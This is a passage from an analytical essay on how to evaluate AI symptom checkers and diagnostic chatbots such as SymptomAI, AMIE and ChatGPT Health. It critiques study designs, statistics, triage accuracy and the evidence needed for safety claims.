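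The odds ratio here is 18/7, or 2.57, almost the same as SymptomAI's. It means that when only one of the two lists contained the diagnosis, that list was the system's 72% of the time, not that the system was two and a half times as accurate. The gap in accuracy depends on how often only one list contained the diagnosis. With an odds ratio of 2.56, the gap would be about 9 percentage points if this happened in 20% of cases, and nearly 18 points if it happened in 40%. An evaluator should therefore report all four counts, or at least both accuracies, next to the odds ratio.

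SymptomAI had lists from two clinicians for every case. Breda and colleagues picked one at random for each case, ran the test, repeated this 1,000 times and reported the median result. They therefore compared the system with a typical single clinician from the panel, which is reasonable, though two clinicians pooling their ideas might have done better.

Resampling can't make up for having only three doctors. Suppose the accuracy of individual family physicians varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of three would typically be about 3 points from the average of all family physicians, however many transcripts they read. The p-value below 0.001 is good evidence that SymptomAI would beat these three on more conversations of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it would beat other doctors.

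#### Doctors who couldn't ask

The physicians could not ask their own questions, and their instructions barred them from using Google, Gemini or ChatGPT. A doctor who read the three short messages from the participant with Hashimoto's disease would probably have wanted to ask about weight gain, feeling cold and thyroid disease in the family.

Breda and colleagues accept this limitation but think its effects are "subtle". They argue mainly that SymptomAI also beat the physicians on the conversations that clinicians rated highest, which had enough information for a plausible differential. If those conversations were missing nothing important, the physicians lost little by being unable to ask questions.

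This reply has some merit, but a reader who sees only the transcript can't know what another question would have revealed. The woman with rib pain who was really having a heart attack gave clear answers to sensible questions, and a reader might well have rated her transcript highly.

Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. SymptomAI and the physicians did similarly well when the physicians felt confident in their own lists, but the system did significantly better when they felt neutral or unconfident. Breda and colleagues take this as a sign that the system copes well with limited information, and they may be right. But these are also the conversations in which a doctor would have kept asking questions, so we would expect the same pattern if the ban on questions had hurt the doctors. Easy cases also leave less room for either side to do better. The reply doesn't address the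 ban on looking things up.

Each physician in the study stated how much more information they would need to be very confident, and which crucial questions they would have asked. An evaluator could use these answers to compare the system with physicians only in cases where the physician needed no more information, which would be better than relying on a general rating of quality. It would be better still to have doctors conduct a randomly chosen share of the interviews.

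The comparison supports the claim that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote better lists of diagnoses than three family physicians who worked from transcripts of its interviews. That is a real achievement for an outdated model. The paper's conclusion that SymptomAI's "end-to-end real-world performance is superior to board certified clinicians" goes well beyond this result, because the clinicians did not interview the patients themselves.

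### Interviewing the same patient

Breda and colleagues also defend their design by citing an earlier study in which the doctors did ask their own questions. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 primary care physicians with an early version of AMIE, which had extra training on medical dialogues that the clinic version lacked. Patient actors played 159 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. This crossover design gives both sides the same cases, and the random order stops either side from always getting the better-rehearsed performance.

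Specialist physicians judged AMIE's differentials more accurate than those of the physicians it was compared with, at every list length from one to ten. The comparison was unfair at the longer lengths because AMIE always gave ten diagnoses, while the compared physicians gave 5.36 on average. But each of them gave at least three, so list length can't explain AMIE's lead in top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracy, which was also significant.

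Tu and colleagues then had AMIE write new diagnosis lists from the physicians' interviews. An auto-rater scored these about as accurate as the lists from AMIE's own interviews, and both sets as more accurate than the physicians' lists. The physicians seem to have gathered the facts about as well as AMIE did, which suggests that AMIE's advantage lies in drawing conclusions from them. This is the best support for Breda and colleagues' reply, but it comes from a different system and from interviews with actors who knew their story.

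The physicians in this study also had to work by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them. Typing deprived them of cues they normally use, such as the patient's voice, skin colour and breathing, which a text-based system never has. Tu and colleagues say that their study doesn't represent usual practice. The same limit applies to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which extended the text-chat design to three visits per patient.

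Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison to live video in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*. Ten medical residents acted out 20 scenarios with three primary care physicians and with three AI systems, including Google's AI co-clinician. This time the physicians scored higher overall on the checklists written for each case, although AI co-clinician came close to them on general ratings of its differential diagnoses and matched them on triage.

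These two studies can't isolate the effect of the medium, because the systems, doctors and rating scales also differed. The video scenarios required looking and listening, which favoured the doctors, and each side had only 30 encounters. Still, an evaluator who wants to claim that a symptom checker does better than a doctor's appointment should compare it with doctors who talk to patients rather than type.

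### Seeing the patient in practice

The AMIE clinic study let AMIE and the clinicians work in their usual ways. AMIE interviewed patients by chat, and the clinicians saw them in person or by telehealth. A panel then extracted the clinicians' differentials from the medical records, and three physicians rated each pair of differentials without knowing which was AMIE's.

AMIE tended to write longer lists than the clinicians, which could have revealed which list was AMIE's, so the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both lists in a chatbot's style. Because rewriting could have introduced errors, they checked a sample of 30 rewritten outputs from each side and flagged three clinically significant changes in AMIE's and none in the clinicians'.

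Cutting the lists to equal length allows a fair comparison of their quality, but the result then applies to the shortened lists rather than the full ones. AMIE's lists needed seven entries to reach 90% accuracy, and the raters often saw fewer. The clinicians' lists may also have been incomplete, since doctors don't write down everything they consider.

The table shows the median of the three ratings for each patient.

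| Whose differential was better | Patients (of 98) |
|---|---|
| Clinician's, much better | 9 |
| Clinician's, slightly better | 9 |
| Equal | 67 |
| AMIE's, slightly better | 11 |
| AMIE's, much better | 2 |

The median rating can be "equal" even when the raters disagreed, for example when one preferred AMIE, one preferred the clinician and one saw no difference.

The raters also tried to guess which output came from AMIE. They made a guess in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, clearly more than the 50% expected by chance. The blinding was therefore only partly successful, although Brodeur and colleagues present the 59% figure as a sign that it worked. The raters saw management plans as well as differentials, and the plans may have revealed the source.

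#### Unequal information

AMIE had only its chat with the patient, while the clinicians had also examined the patient and could read the medical record. Most of the clinicians had also had the chance to read AMIE's transcript, including its list of diagnoses.

AMIE may have done well to keep up with clinicians who had much more information, but some of the 67 ties may have arisen because clinicians read AMIE's list and agreed with it. They would then have written similar lists, which the raters would have called equal. The study had no group of clinicians working without AMIE, so we can't tell how many ties arose this way. We also can't tell how AMIE would have compared with clinicians who had only the chat, or how it would have done with the examination and the record.

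This comparison leaves out the system's 90% accuracy because Brodeur and colleagues report no equivalent figure for the clinicians. Such a figure would have meant little, since many of the final diagnoses were the clinicians' own.

#### Agreement with specialists in a vertigo clinic

In *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an interviewing system built on DeepSeek-R1 with dizzy patients at five hospitals in China. The specialists who diagnosed the patients didn't see the system's output, so it couldn't influence them. The system's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's for 140 of 176 patients (79.5%).

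That figure measures how the system performed with a nurse's help. The nurse read the questions aloud and typed in the answers, leaving out fillers and self-corrections, and nobody checked how accurate the typed answers were. Someone using a symptom checker alone on a phone wouldn't have this help. The system also had an easier task than a general symptom checker, because it started with the information that every patient had come about dizziness. The researchers excluded 14 patients whose specialists hadn't reached a firm diagnosis.

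The specialists' diagnoses were the reference, so the system's 79.5% agreement with them doesn't show whether it or the specialists were more accurate. For comparison, in Lu and colleagues' study, another specialist reviewed the full records of 40 patients, ten from each of the four most common conditions, and agreed with the original diagnosis in 35 (87.5%). The system's agreement on the same four conditions, weighted equally, was about 82%. The system came fairly close to a second specialist who had the test results, but 40 patients are too few to measure the gap well.

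In a separate direct comparison, Lu and colleagues gave ten language models and five specialists the same 227 written histories. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, named the right diagnosis first in 69.6% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the specialists' majority vote, but no model was significantly better than the vote. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one doctor picked at random, so this result isn't directly comparable with SymptomAI's.

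### What "no significant difference" means

A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. In the AMIE clinic study, raters preferred the clinician's differential for 18 patients and AMIE's for 13, a gap of 5 percentage points in the clinicians' favour. This gap was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points in the clinicians' favour to 6 points in AMIE's, so the study does not show that their differentials were equally good.

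The raters also scored each differential separately on a five-point scale. The published counts give an average of 4.54 for the clinicians and 4.38 for AMIE, and the reported p-value is 0.6. Brodeur and colleagues corrected their p-values for having asked five questions, which in effect multiplies each by five, so the uncorrected value would be about 0.12. This correction is sensible when researchers are looking for differences, because it prevents false alarms, but it also makes a finding of no significant difference easier to get when that is the result they hope for.

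To show that a system is about as good as doctors, an evaluator needs a non-inferiority test. This requires a margin, the largest deficit that would still be acceptable, fixed before the study starts. The system passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the right side of the margin. With a margin of 10 points, AMIE's differentials would not have passed, because the interval allows a deficit of 16. (The study wasn't designed for such a test. Its size depended on how many patients the clinic could supply.)

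### How many cases

Even a simple accuracy figure is less precise than it looks. For a proportion p from n cases, a good 95% interval is Wilson's:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval is roughly 82% to 94% for AMIE's 88 of 98, and 46% to 66% for its 55 correct first diagnoses. These intervals account only for chance variation in which patients were included. Errors in the reference diagnoses or in the matching add further uncertainty.

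To estimate accuracy to within d on either side with 95% confidence, a study needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² cases, where p is the expected accuracy. If p is 90%, that is about 140 cases for 5 percentage points either way and 385 for 3 points. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases.

A non-inferiority comparison on the same cases depends on D, the share of cases in which only one side has the diagnosis. If the two sides are in truth equally good, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

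n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / margin²

| Share of cases where only one side is right | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 118 | 471 |
| 25% | 196 | 784 |
| 35% | 275 | 1,098 |

A pilot study can estimate D, the share of cases in which only the system or only the doctor is correct. It's wise to also allow for the system being slightly worse than the doctors. If it is 2 points worse, the study needs 306 cases instead of 196. Where pairing is possible, it greatly reduces the number of patients needed. With separate groups of patients and an accuracy of about 70%, a 10-point margin would require 330 patients in each group.

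Evaluators should base the margin on medical judgement, not on how many patients they can recruit. A margin of 10 percentage points means accepting that the system might miss the diagnosis in one more patient out of every ten than clinicians would. That could be tolerable for people who would otherwise see nobody, but hard to defend for people who could see a doctor the same day.

The margin also has to be much smaller than the doctors' lead over a trivial method. If a program that always lists the same five common conditions scores only 12 points below the doctors, evaluators using a margin of 10 could declare a system barely better than that program to be as good as a doctor. Running such a program on the test cases takes almost no effort, and evaluators should do it before they choose a margin.

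### Reporting guidelines

The appropriate reporting guideline depends on the study design. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, which covers the development and evaluation of language models. Lu and colleagues used STARD, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of AI systems and, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, adds 11 items to the usual trial checklist. SPIRIT-AI is the equivalent for trial protocols. CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and DECIDE-AI, for early tests of AI decision support in live clinical use, are also worth consulting.

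*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that guidelines written for older kinds of AI don't fully fit language models, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Many researchers don't follow the newer guidelines yet. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* examined eight studies of conversational systems and found that only one cited a guideline for LLM research and none printed its prompts in full.

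A comparison can be unfair even when its checklist is complete. To judge whether it is fair, readers need to know what each side could see, ask and look up, how many clinicians took part, how long the lists of diagnoses were, and whether the clinicians had read the system's answer before writing their own.

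## What a diagnostic score leaves out about safety

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who use a symptom checker, 20 need care today. One system lists the right diagnosis for 90% of the other 980 (882 people) but for none of the 20, so its accuracy is 88%. A second system lists the right diagnosis for 85% of the 980 and for 19 of the 20, so its accuracy is 85%. The second system scores lower, although it is far safer.

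Urgent cases make up only 2% of the total, so getting all of them right instead of all of them wrong adds two points to the score. By comparison, AMIE gained eight points in the clinic study just from counting near matches.

### Counting the urgent cases separately

The remedy is to report sensitivity for urgent cases alongside the overall score:

sensitivity = (urgent cases that the system treats as urgent) / (all urgent cases)

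If we count a case as treated as urgent whenever a system lists its diagnosis, the first system has a sensitivity of 0% and the second 95%. Weighting dangerous conditions more heavily in the list score is no substitute for measuring sensitivity, because a weighted score is still an average.

Twenty urgent cases are too few for a good estimate. If a system catches 19 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 76% to 99%. To estimate a sensitivity of around 95% to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 73 urgent cases, and to within 3 points, about 203. If 2% of users are urgent cases, finding that many would take roughly 3,650 or 10,000 users, respectively. Deliberately adding urgent cases to the test avoids having to recruit so many users, but the overall accuracy then no longer describes ordinary users. This is another reason to report overall accuracy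 and sensitivity for urgent cases separately.

Sensitivity needs to be reported with the false-positive rate, because a program that sends everybody to the emergency department has a sensitivity of 100%. If the rival system sends 19 of the 20 urgent users to urgent care, along with 10% of the other 980, it sends 117 people, of whom only 16% need to go. That many unnecessary visits may be acceptable in order to catch 19 of the 20 urgent cases, but readers need both rates to judge.

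### The right disease and the wrong advice

The order of a list of diagnoses depends on how likely each one is, but the disposition (the advice on where and how soon to seek care) should also depend on what would happen if the patient waited. For example, a heart attack might be near the bottom of the list because its probability is only 3%, but a 3% chance is still a good reason to go to hospital.

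A system can get the diagnosis wrong but the advice about urgency right, or the reverse. If it mistakes a heart attack for a blood clot in the lung but tells the patient to call an ambulance, the advice is right even though its top-1 accuracy for that patient is zero. If it correctly names diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, but suggests an appointment later in the week, it gets full marks for the diagnosis even though the delay could kill the patient.

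Evaluators usually score dispositions on a scale of three to five levels. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. Averages can mislead here too, because opposite errors cancel. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers four levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the advised one. Telling an emergency patient to wait a day scores −1, and sending somebody with a cold to the doctor can score +1, so the two average zero. The paper also reports the size of each error without its sign, which stops errors from cancelling but treats these two as equally bad. Its main outcome, the share of emergencies that received less urgent advice, avoids both problems.

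### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The best-known test of disposition is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February. Testing began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the general public, on January 7. According to the study's log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5-mini.

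The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Three physicians independently set the correct level for each vignette, with very high agreement (kappa 0.90). Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half accepted two neighbouring ones.

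The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

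The advice was acceptable in about 81% of the 960 responses, but that average doesn't show the result in the last row, just as the 88% figure didn't show the results for the 20 urgent users.

In some of the missed emergencies, the explanation identified the danger. One response described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In another, ChatGPT Health described an asthma attack as "unstable" and gave the same advice. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have counted the first response as correct.

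#### How much the 52% covers

The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no under-triage in 128 responses. They conclude that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how the illness will progress. This is plausible, but two illnesses are too few to establish it.

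A reviewer also pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the advice, so the study did not amount to 960 separate tests of the system. For emergencies, counting illnesses is more informative. Of the six emergency illnesses, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one nearly always, another sometimes and the other four never. That is enough to show a serious fault, but not to estimate how often the product misses emergencies in general.

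The under-triage rate also depends on the reference standard. For 24 vignettes, including those on appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the panel accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours, and 99.5% of the responses were acceptable. A stricter panel might have called some of these cases emergencies, which could have raised or lowered the under-triage rate.

#### Over-triage and the minimising relatives

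The 65% over-triage rate comes from four harmless conditions. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of the time when the vignette included measurements and 95% of the time when it didn't. People at home rarely have measurements, so the higher figure is closer to their situation. But Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the same correct answer after removing the evidence for it. For a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, the reference answer was to monitor it at home. They counted any more urgent advice as an error, even an appointment in the next few weeks, though many doctors would want to see that patient at some point.

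The odds ratio of 11.7 for relatives who play symptoms down applies only to the vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the advice differed from its baseline in 13.3% of responses when a relative made such a remark and 3.3% when none did. Those raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same case.

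Just over half of the 40 changes (21) were towards less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level. In the urgent cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it (13.4% against 17.9%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The remarks influenced the system's responses, but the study gives little evidence that they made it more dangerous.

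#### Warnings that don't work

A developer should not rely on low confidence to flag dangerous cases, because a system can be confident about the emergencies it misses. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when its advice was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies, all with high stated confidence. AMIE's confidence rose whether or not its diagnosis was right.

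The explanations may not help either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health was the most accurate system in the paper's own triage test, at 84.6%, but that 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. A user who reads a fluent, partly invented explanation has no good way to tell whether to believe the advice.

ChatGPT Health also has a banner that links to a suicide crisis line, and a diagnostic score would not detect when the banner fails to appear. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when the vignette included normal results.

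### Objections and a re-test

This study tested ChatGPT Health's first response to a vignette, not its ability to interview a patient. Each vignette was a single message in a new conversation. The prompt required the system to choose one of four lettered options using only the information in that message, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. The company also said that it keeps updating the model. The objection about typical use has some force. ChatGPT Health invites people to upload their medical records and health app data, according to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, and the test used neither.

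A journal reviewer made a similar criticism before publication and suggested letting the system answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the lettered answers because they make scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that this could suppress hedged advice. They also argued that the true error rate is probably no lower than the one they measured, because real users give messier information. That doesn't follow, because a system that can ask questions may recover what a messy message leaves out.

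Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they ran the 60 published vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and so on, through six general-purpose models. These included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than the models in use in December 2026. They compared the original prompt with three alternatives. When the models answered freely, two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged which of the four levels the advice amounted to.

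| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varies by less than six points, but under-triage of emergencies triples. An evaluator who looked only at the third column might conclude that the format hardly matters.

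Every under-triaged free-text answer to the patient-style messages gave advice that the judges scored as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical answer told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. That is much better advice than "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the scale had no level for "today", and the judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. An evaluator can fix much of this by adding a same-day level and marking conditional advice separately.

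But conditional advice keeps patients safe only if they have a meter, use it and understand the result. The fair test would let the system ask for the reading and then assess how it uses the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend this, with the patient's answers written in advance so that no language model has to improvise them.

They also tested their own asthma scenario, where the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in 25 of 25 when it answered freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The same change of format can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous, depending on the case and the model.

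Still, the format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs of the asthma case with measurements. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 responses to that case, including its response to the variant that the other models received. The six models were also right in all 12 runs of the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 5 of 16 responses. Since the other models answered correctly in the same format, the fault probably lies in the product.

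The six models mostly under-triaged the asthma case without measurements in every format. Either they share a weakness or the reference answer is too strict. A physician on the re-test's team did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for someone who can still speak in full sentences. The original researchers based their reference answer on guidelines, and in the version with measurements, the raised carbon dioxide and weak breathing test support it. The version without measurements kept the same reference answer but left out that evidence.

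In an earlier version of the re-test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that the format "drives" triage failure. They withdrew that claim after the larger experiment and now say only that measured accuracy depends on the format. Their new emergency figures are still based on four vignettes and two illnesses, so they are no better than the original study's as estimates of how often a system misses emergencies.

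### What the real-patient studies found about harm

SymptomAI's clinicians rated harm as well as accuracy. They finished each case by judging what harm the chat might cause, how severe and how likely it would be, and how harmful the chat was overall. Breda and colleagues chart these ratings in an appendix but leave them out of their main results. Their conclusion says that structured interviews offer an opportunity for "safer" differential diagnoses, but the randomised comparison behind that statement measured accuracy.

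The clinicians' ratings also cover only people who had received a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Someone with an illness that needed treatment who stayed home because the list reassured them would be missing from the sample, unless they saw a provider in time to report back. Clinicians could imagine such harm when they read a transcript, but the study could not observe it.

SymptomAI's accuracy figures also can't replace a measure of sensitivity for urgent cases, because Breda and colleagues group them by type of illness, not urgency. For example, the cardiovascular category, with 105 cases and a top-5 accuracy of 69.5%, combines blocked arteries, rhythm problems and poor circulation in the legs. The top-5 list included the correct diagnosis in three of the five cancer cases, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 88%.

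#### No safety stops in 100 chats

The AMIE clinic study was designed mainly to test safety and feasibility. The physician watching each chat had to stop it if the patient might harm themselves or others, became very distressed by it, faced potential clinical harm, or asked to end it. Brodeur and colleagues report that no chat met these criteria.

It is good news if none of 100 conversations needed stopping, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. After n conversations with no stops, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 needs stopping would therefore take about 3,000 conversations with no stops. For a service with a million users who each have one conversation, the difference between 3% and 0.1% is 29,000 people.

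Supervisors also had a less drastic option than stopping a chat. They spoke to every patient straight afterward and had instructions to clarify information and correct mistakes, so a chat could contain a real error without needing a stop. The preprint mentions three occasions on which a supervisor made a remark to the patient. On the first, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. On the second, the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care, and on the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News, reporting on the published version, says that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

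These remarks are more informative than the absence of stops. Two of the three in the preprint were about emergencies, where a symptom checker on somebody's phone would have no supervisor to help it. Six chats in 100 would also imply a true rate of about 3% to 12%. The conversations were safe with a doctor watching and a debrief afterwards, but the study doesn't show how the patients would have fared without either.

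#### Ratings of the management plans

AMIE also drafted a management plan for each patient, covering tests, treatment and follow-up. Neither the patients nor their clinicians saw it. Physicians rated these plans against the clinicians' own and found the clinicians' significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004), but found no significant difference in safety (p = 1.0) or appropriateness (p = 0.1).

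The last figure would be about 0.02 without the correction that Brodeur and colleagues applied for asking five questions, so a real difference is quite possible. Either way, a plan's apparent safety is weak evidence of what happens when a patient follows it.

#### Who was missing

Before patients chatted with AMIE, clinic staff screened out anyone who needed emergency care, which is the most safety-critical part of triage. AMIE sent nobody to the emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues say its ability to do so with real patients remains unstudied.

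The study also excluded patients with known pregnancies and those with mental health complaints, so its good safety record doesn't extend to either group. In pregnancy, ordinary symptoms such as a headache or stomach pain can have dangerous causes, and some people with mental health complaints are at risk of suicide. Participants also had to be existing patients of the practice, speak English as their main language and use a computer instead of a phone, so people who struggle with language or technology were probably underrepresented.

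Breda and colleagues describe no such screening for SymptomAI, and 77 of their 1,228 scored cases were mental health conditions. But every scored case required a participant well enough to report a diagnosis, so the sickest people may be missing from this study too.

### After the user has read the list

A list can do harm even if it contains the right diagnosis. The woman with pain under her ribs, who was having a heart attack, would have seen gallstones listed at 82%. If heart attack had been fourth on the list at 3%, a top-5 score would have counted the case as a success, even though she might still have taken a painkiller and gone to bed.

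False reassurance is hard to study because the people it affects don't see a clinician. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in online searches for symptoms predicted fewer outpatient visits for the same problems. Some of the missing visits were presumably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. Visit counts alone can't distinguish the two, so an evaluator has to find out what was wrong with the people who stayed home.

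A list of possible diagnoses can also frighten people. The physicians who supervised AMIE worried about increasing health anxiety, while clinicians who saw the patients afterwards described them as calmer than people who had searched online. Both may be right about different patients, but neither group measured anxiety. A short questionnaire before the chat, after it and a week later could measure it, if a comparison group without the chat also answered the questionnaire.

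Fear and over-cautious advice both lead people to make unnecessary visits. If a system over-triaged 65% of the 980 people in our 1,000 whose cases weren't urgent, it would give 637 of them more urgent advice than they needed. Most of the harm would be lost time and money, but unneeded tests also carry risks, and a crowded emergency department delays care for the 20 who need it. The AMIE study couldn't measure extra visits because every patient already had an appointment.

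Trust makes each of these effects stronger. Patients had more positive attitudes to AI after a single chat with AMIE, and still did after seeing the clinician. This trust is good for patients only if the system deserves it. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used accurate models chose no better dispositions than people who used whatever resources they liked, so good advice doesn't guarantee a good decision.

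#### The clinician who reads it

A clinician who reads the list before the visit may anchor on it, giving too much weight to the first idea they see. AMIE's supervisors raised this risk. In the 44 surveyed visits where clinicians had a chance to read the chat, they rated the preparation somewhat harmful only once and trusted the information in 64% of cases.

These surveys are poor evidence about anchoring, because people who anchor don't notice it. A clinician who stops looking after reading "sinusitis" will remember the list as helpful. Anchoring is better studied in visits where the list was wrong, and AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in 43 of 98. If an evaluator withholds the list from a random half of clinicians to guard against incorporation bias, they can also compare how often each half missed the true diagnosis in those visits. This works only if the reference diagnosis doesn't depend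 on the clinicians' notes.

### Evidence for a safety claim

A developer who wants to call a symptom checker safe needs at least five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What to report | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent-case sensitivity | Share of urgent cases that the system sends to urgent care, illness by illness | Counting many variants of a few cases as separate cases |
| Over-triage | Share of non-urgent cases with over-urgent advice, and by how many levels | A reference that depends on measurements the user doesn't have |
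| User action | Where people went for care and how soon, compared with people who didn't use the system | Asking only what people intend to do |
| Outcomes | Late diagnoses, emergency admissions and deaths, including among those who stayed at home | Following only the people who report a diagnosis |
| Monitoring | The same rates after each update, and every serious incident | Quoting a result from an older version |

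The benefit of high sensitivity can be lost if users don't follow the system's advice. If the system tells 19 of the 20 urgent users to go to hospital and 80% of those 19 go, about 15 of the 20 get there. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many would have gone without the system. If 16 would have, the system has made matters slightly worse.

Only a comparison group can settle this, ideally in a randomised trial. Deaths are too rare to be a practical main outcome, but a trial could measure how many people with an urgent condition got care the same day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 urgent cases in each group. If 2% of users have an urgent condition, that means recruiting nearly 20,000 people in total. In SymptomAI, 13,917 participants completed a chat, so a large company could run such a trial. The difficult part is following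 everybody up. Medical records would be better for this than phone notifications, which someone in hospital may never open.

The trial would need its own safeguards because participants might come to harm during it. The AMIE study is a reasonable model for the early stages. It began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused for a review of every transcript before the full study went ahead. Live supervision doesn't scale to 20,000 people, but there are less intensive options. Brodeur and colleagues describe one in which a physician has to rate every reply from a health chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes.

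Monitoring has to continue after release because the product keeps changing. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test on January 9–11, 2026 and the textbook emergencies on January 27, and they acknowledge that the model may have changed in between. A developer should rerun a private set of urgent cases before every update and hold the update back if sensitivity falls. Monitoring a large service can also reveal failures too rare to detect reliably in a trial. If one chat in 10,000 ends in serious harm, there would be about two such events in a trial with 20,000 people and about a hundred a month in a service with a million monthly chats. The developer would learn of them only if it had a way to find out what happened to users after they closed the app.
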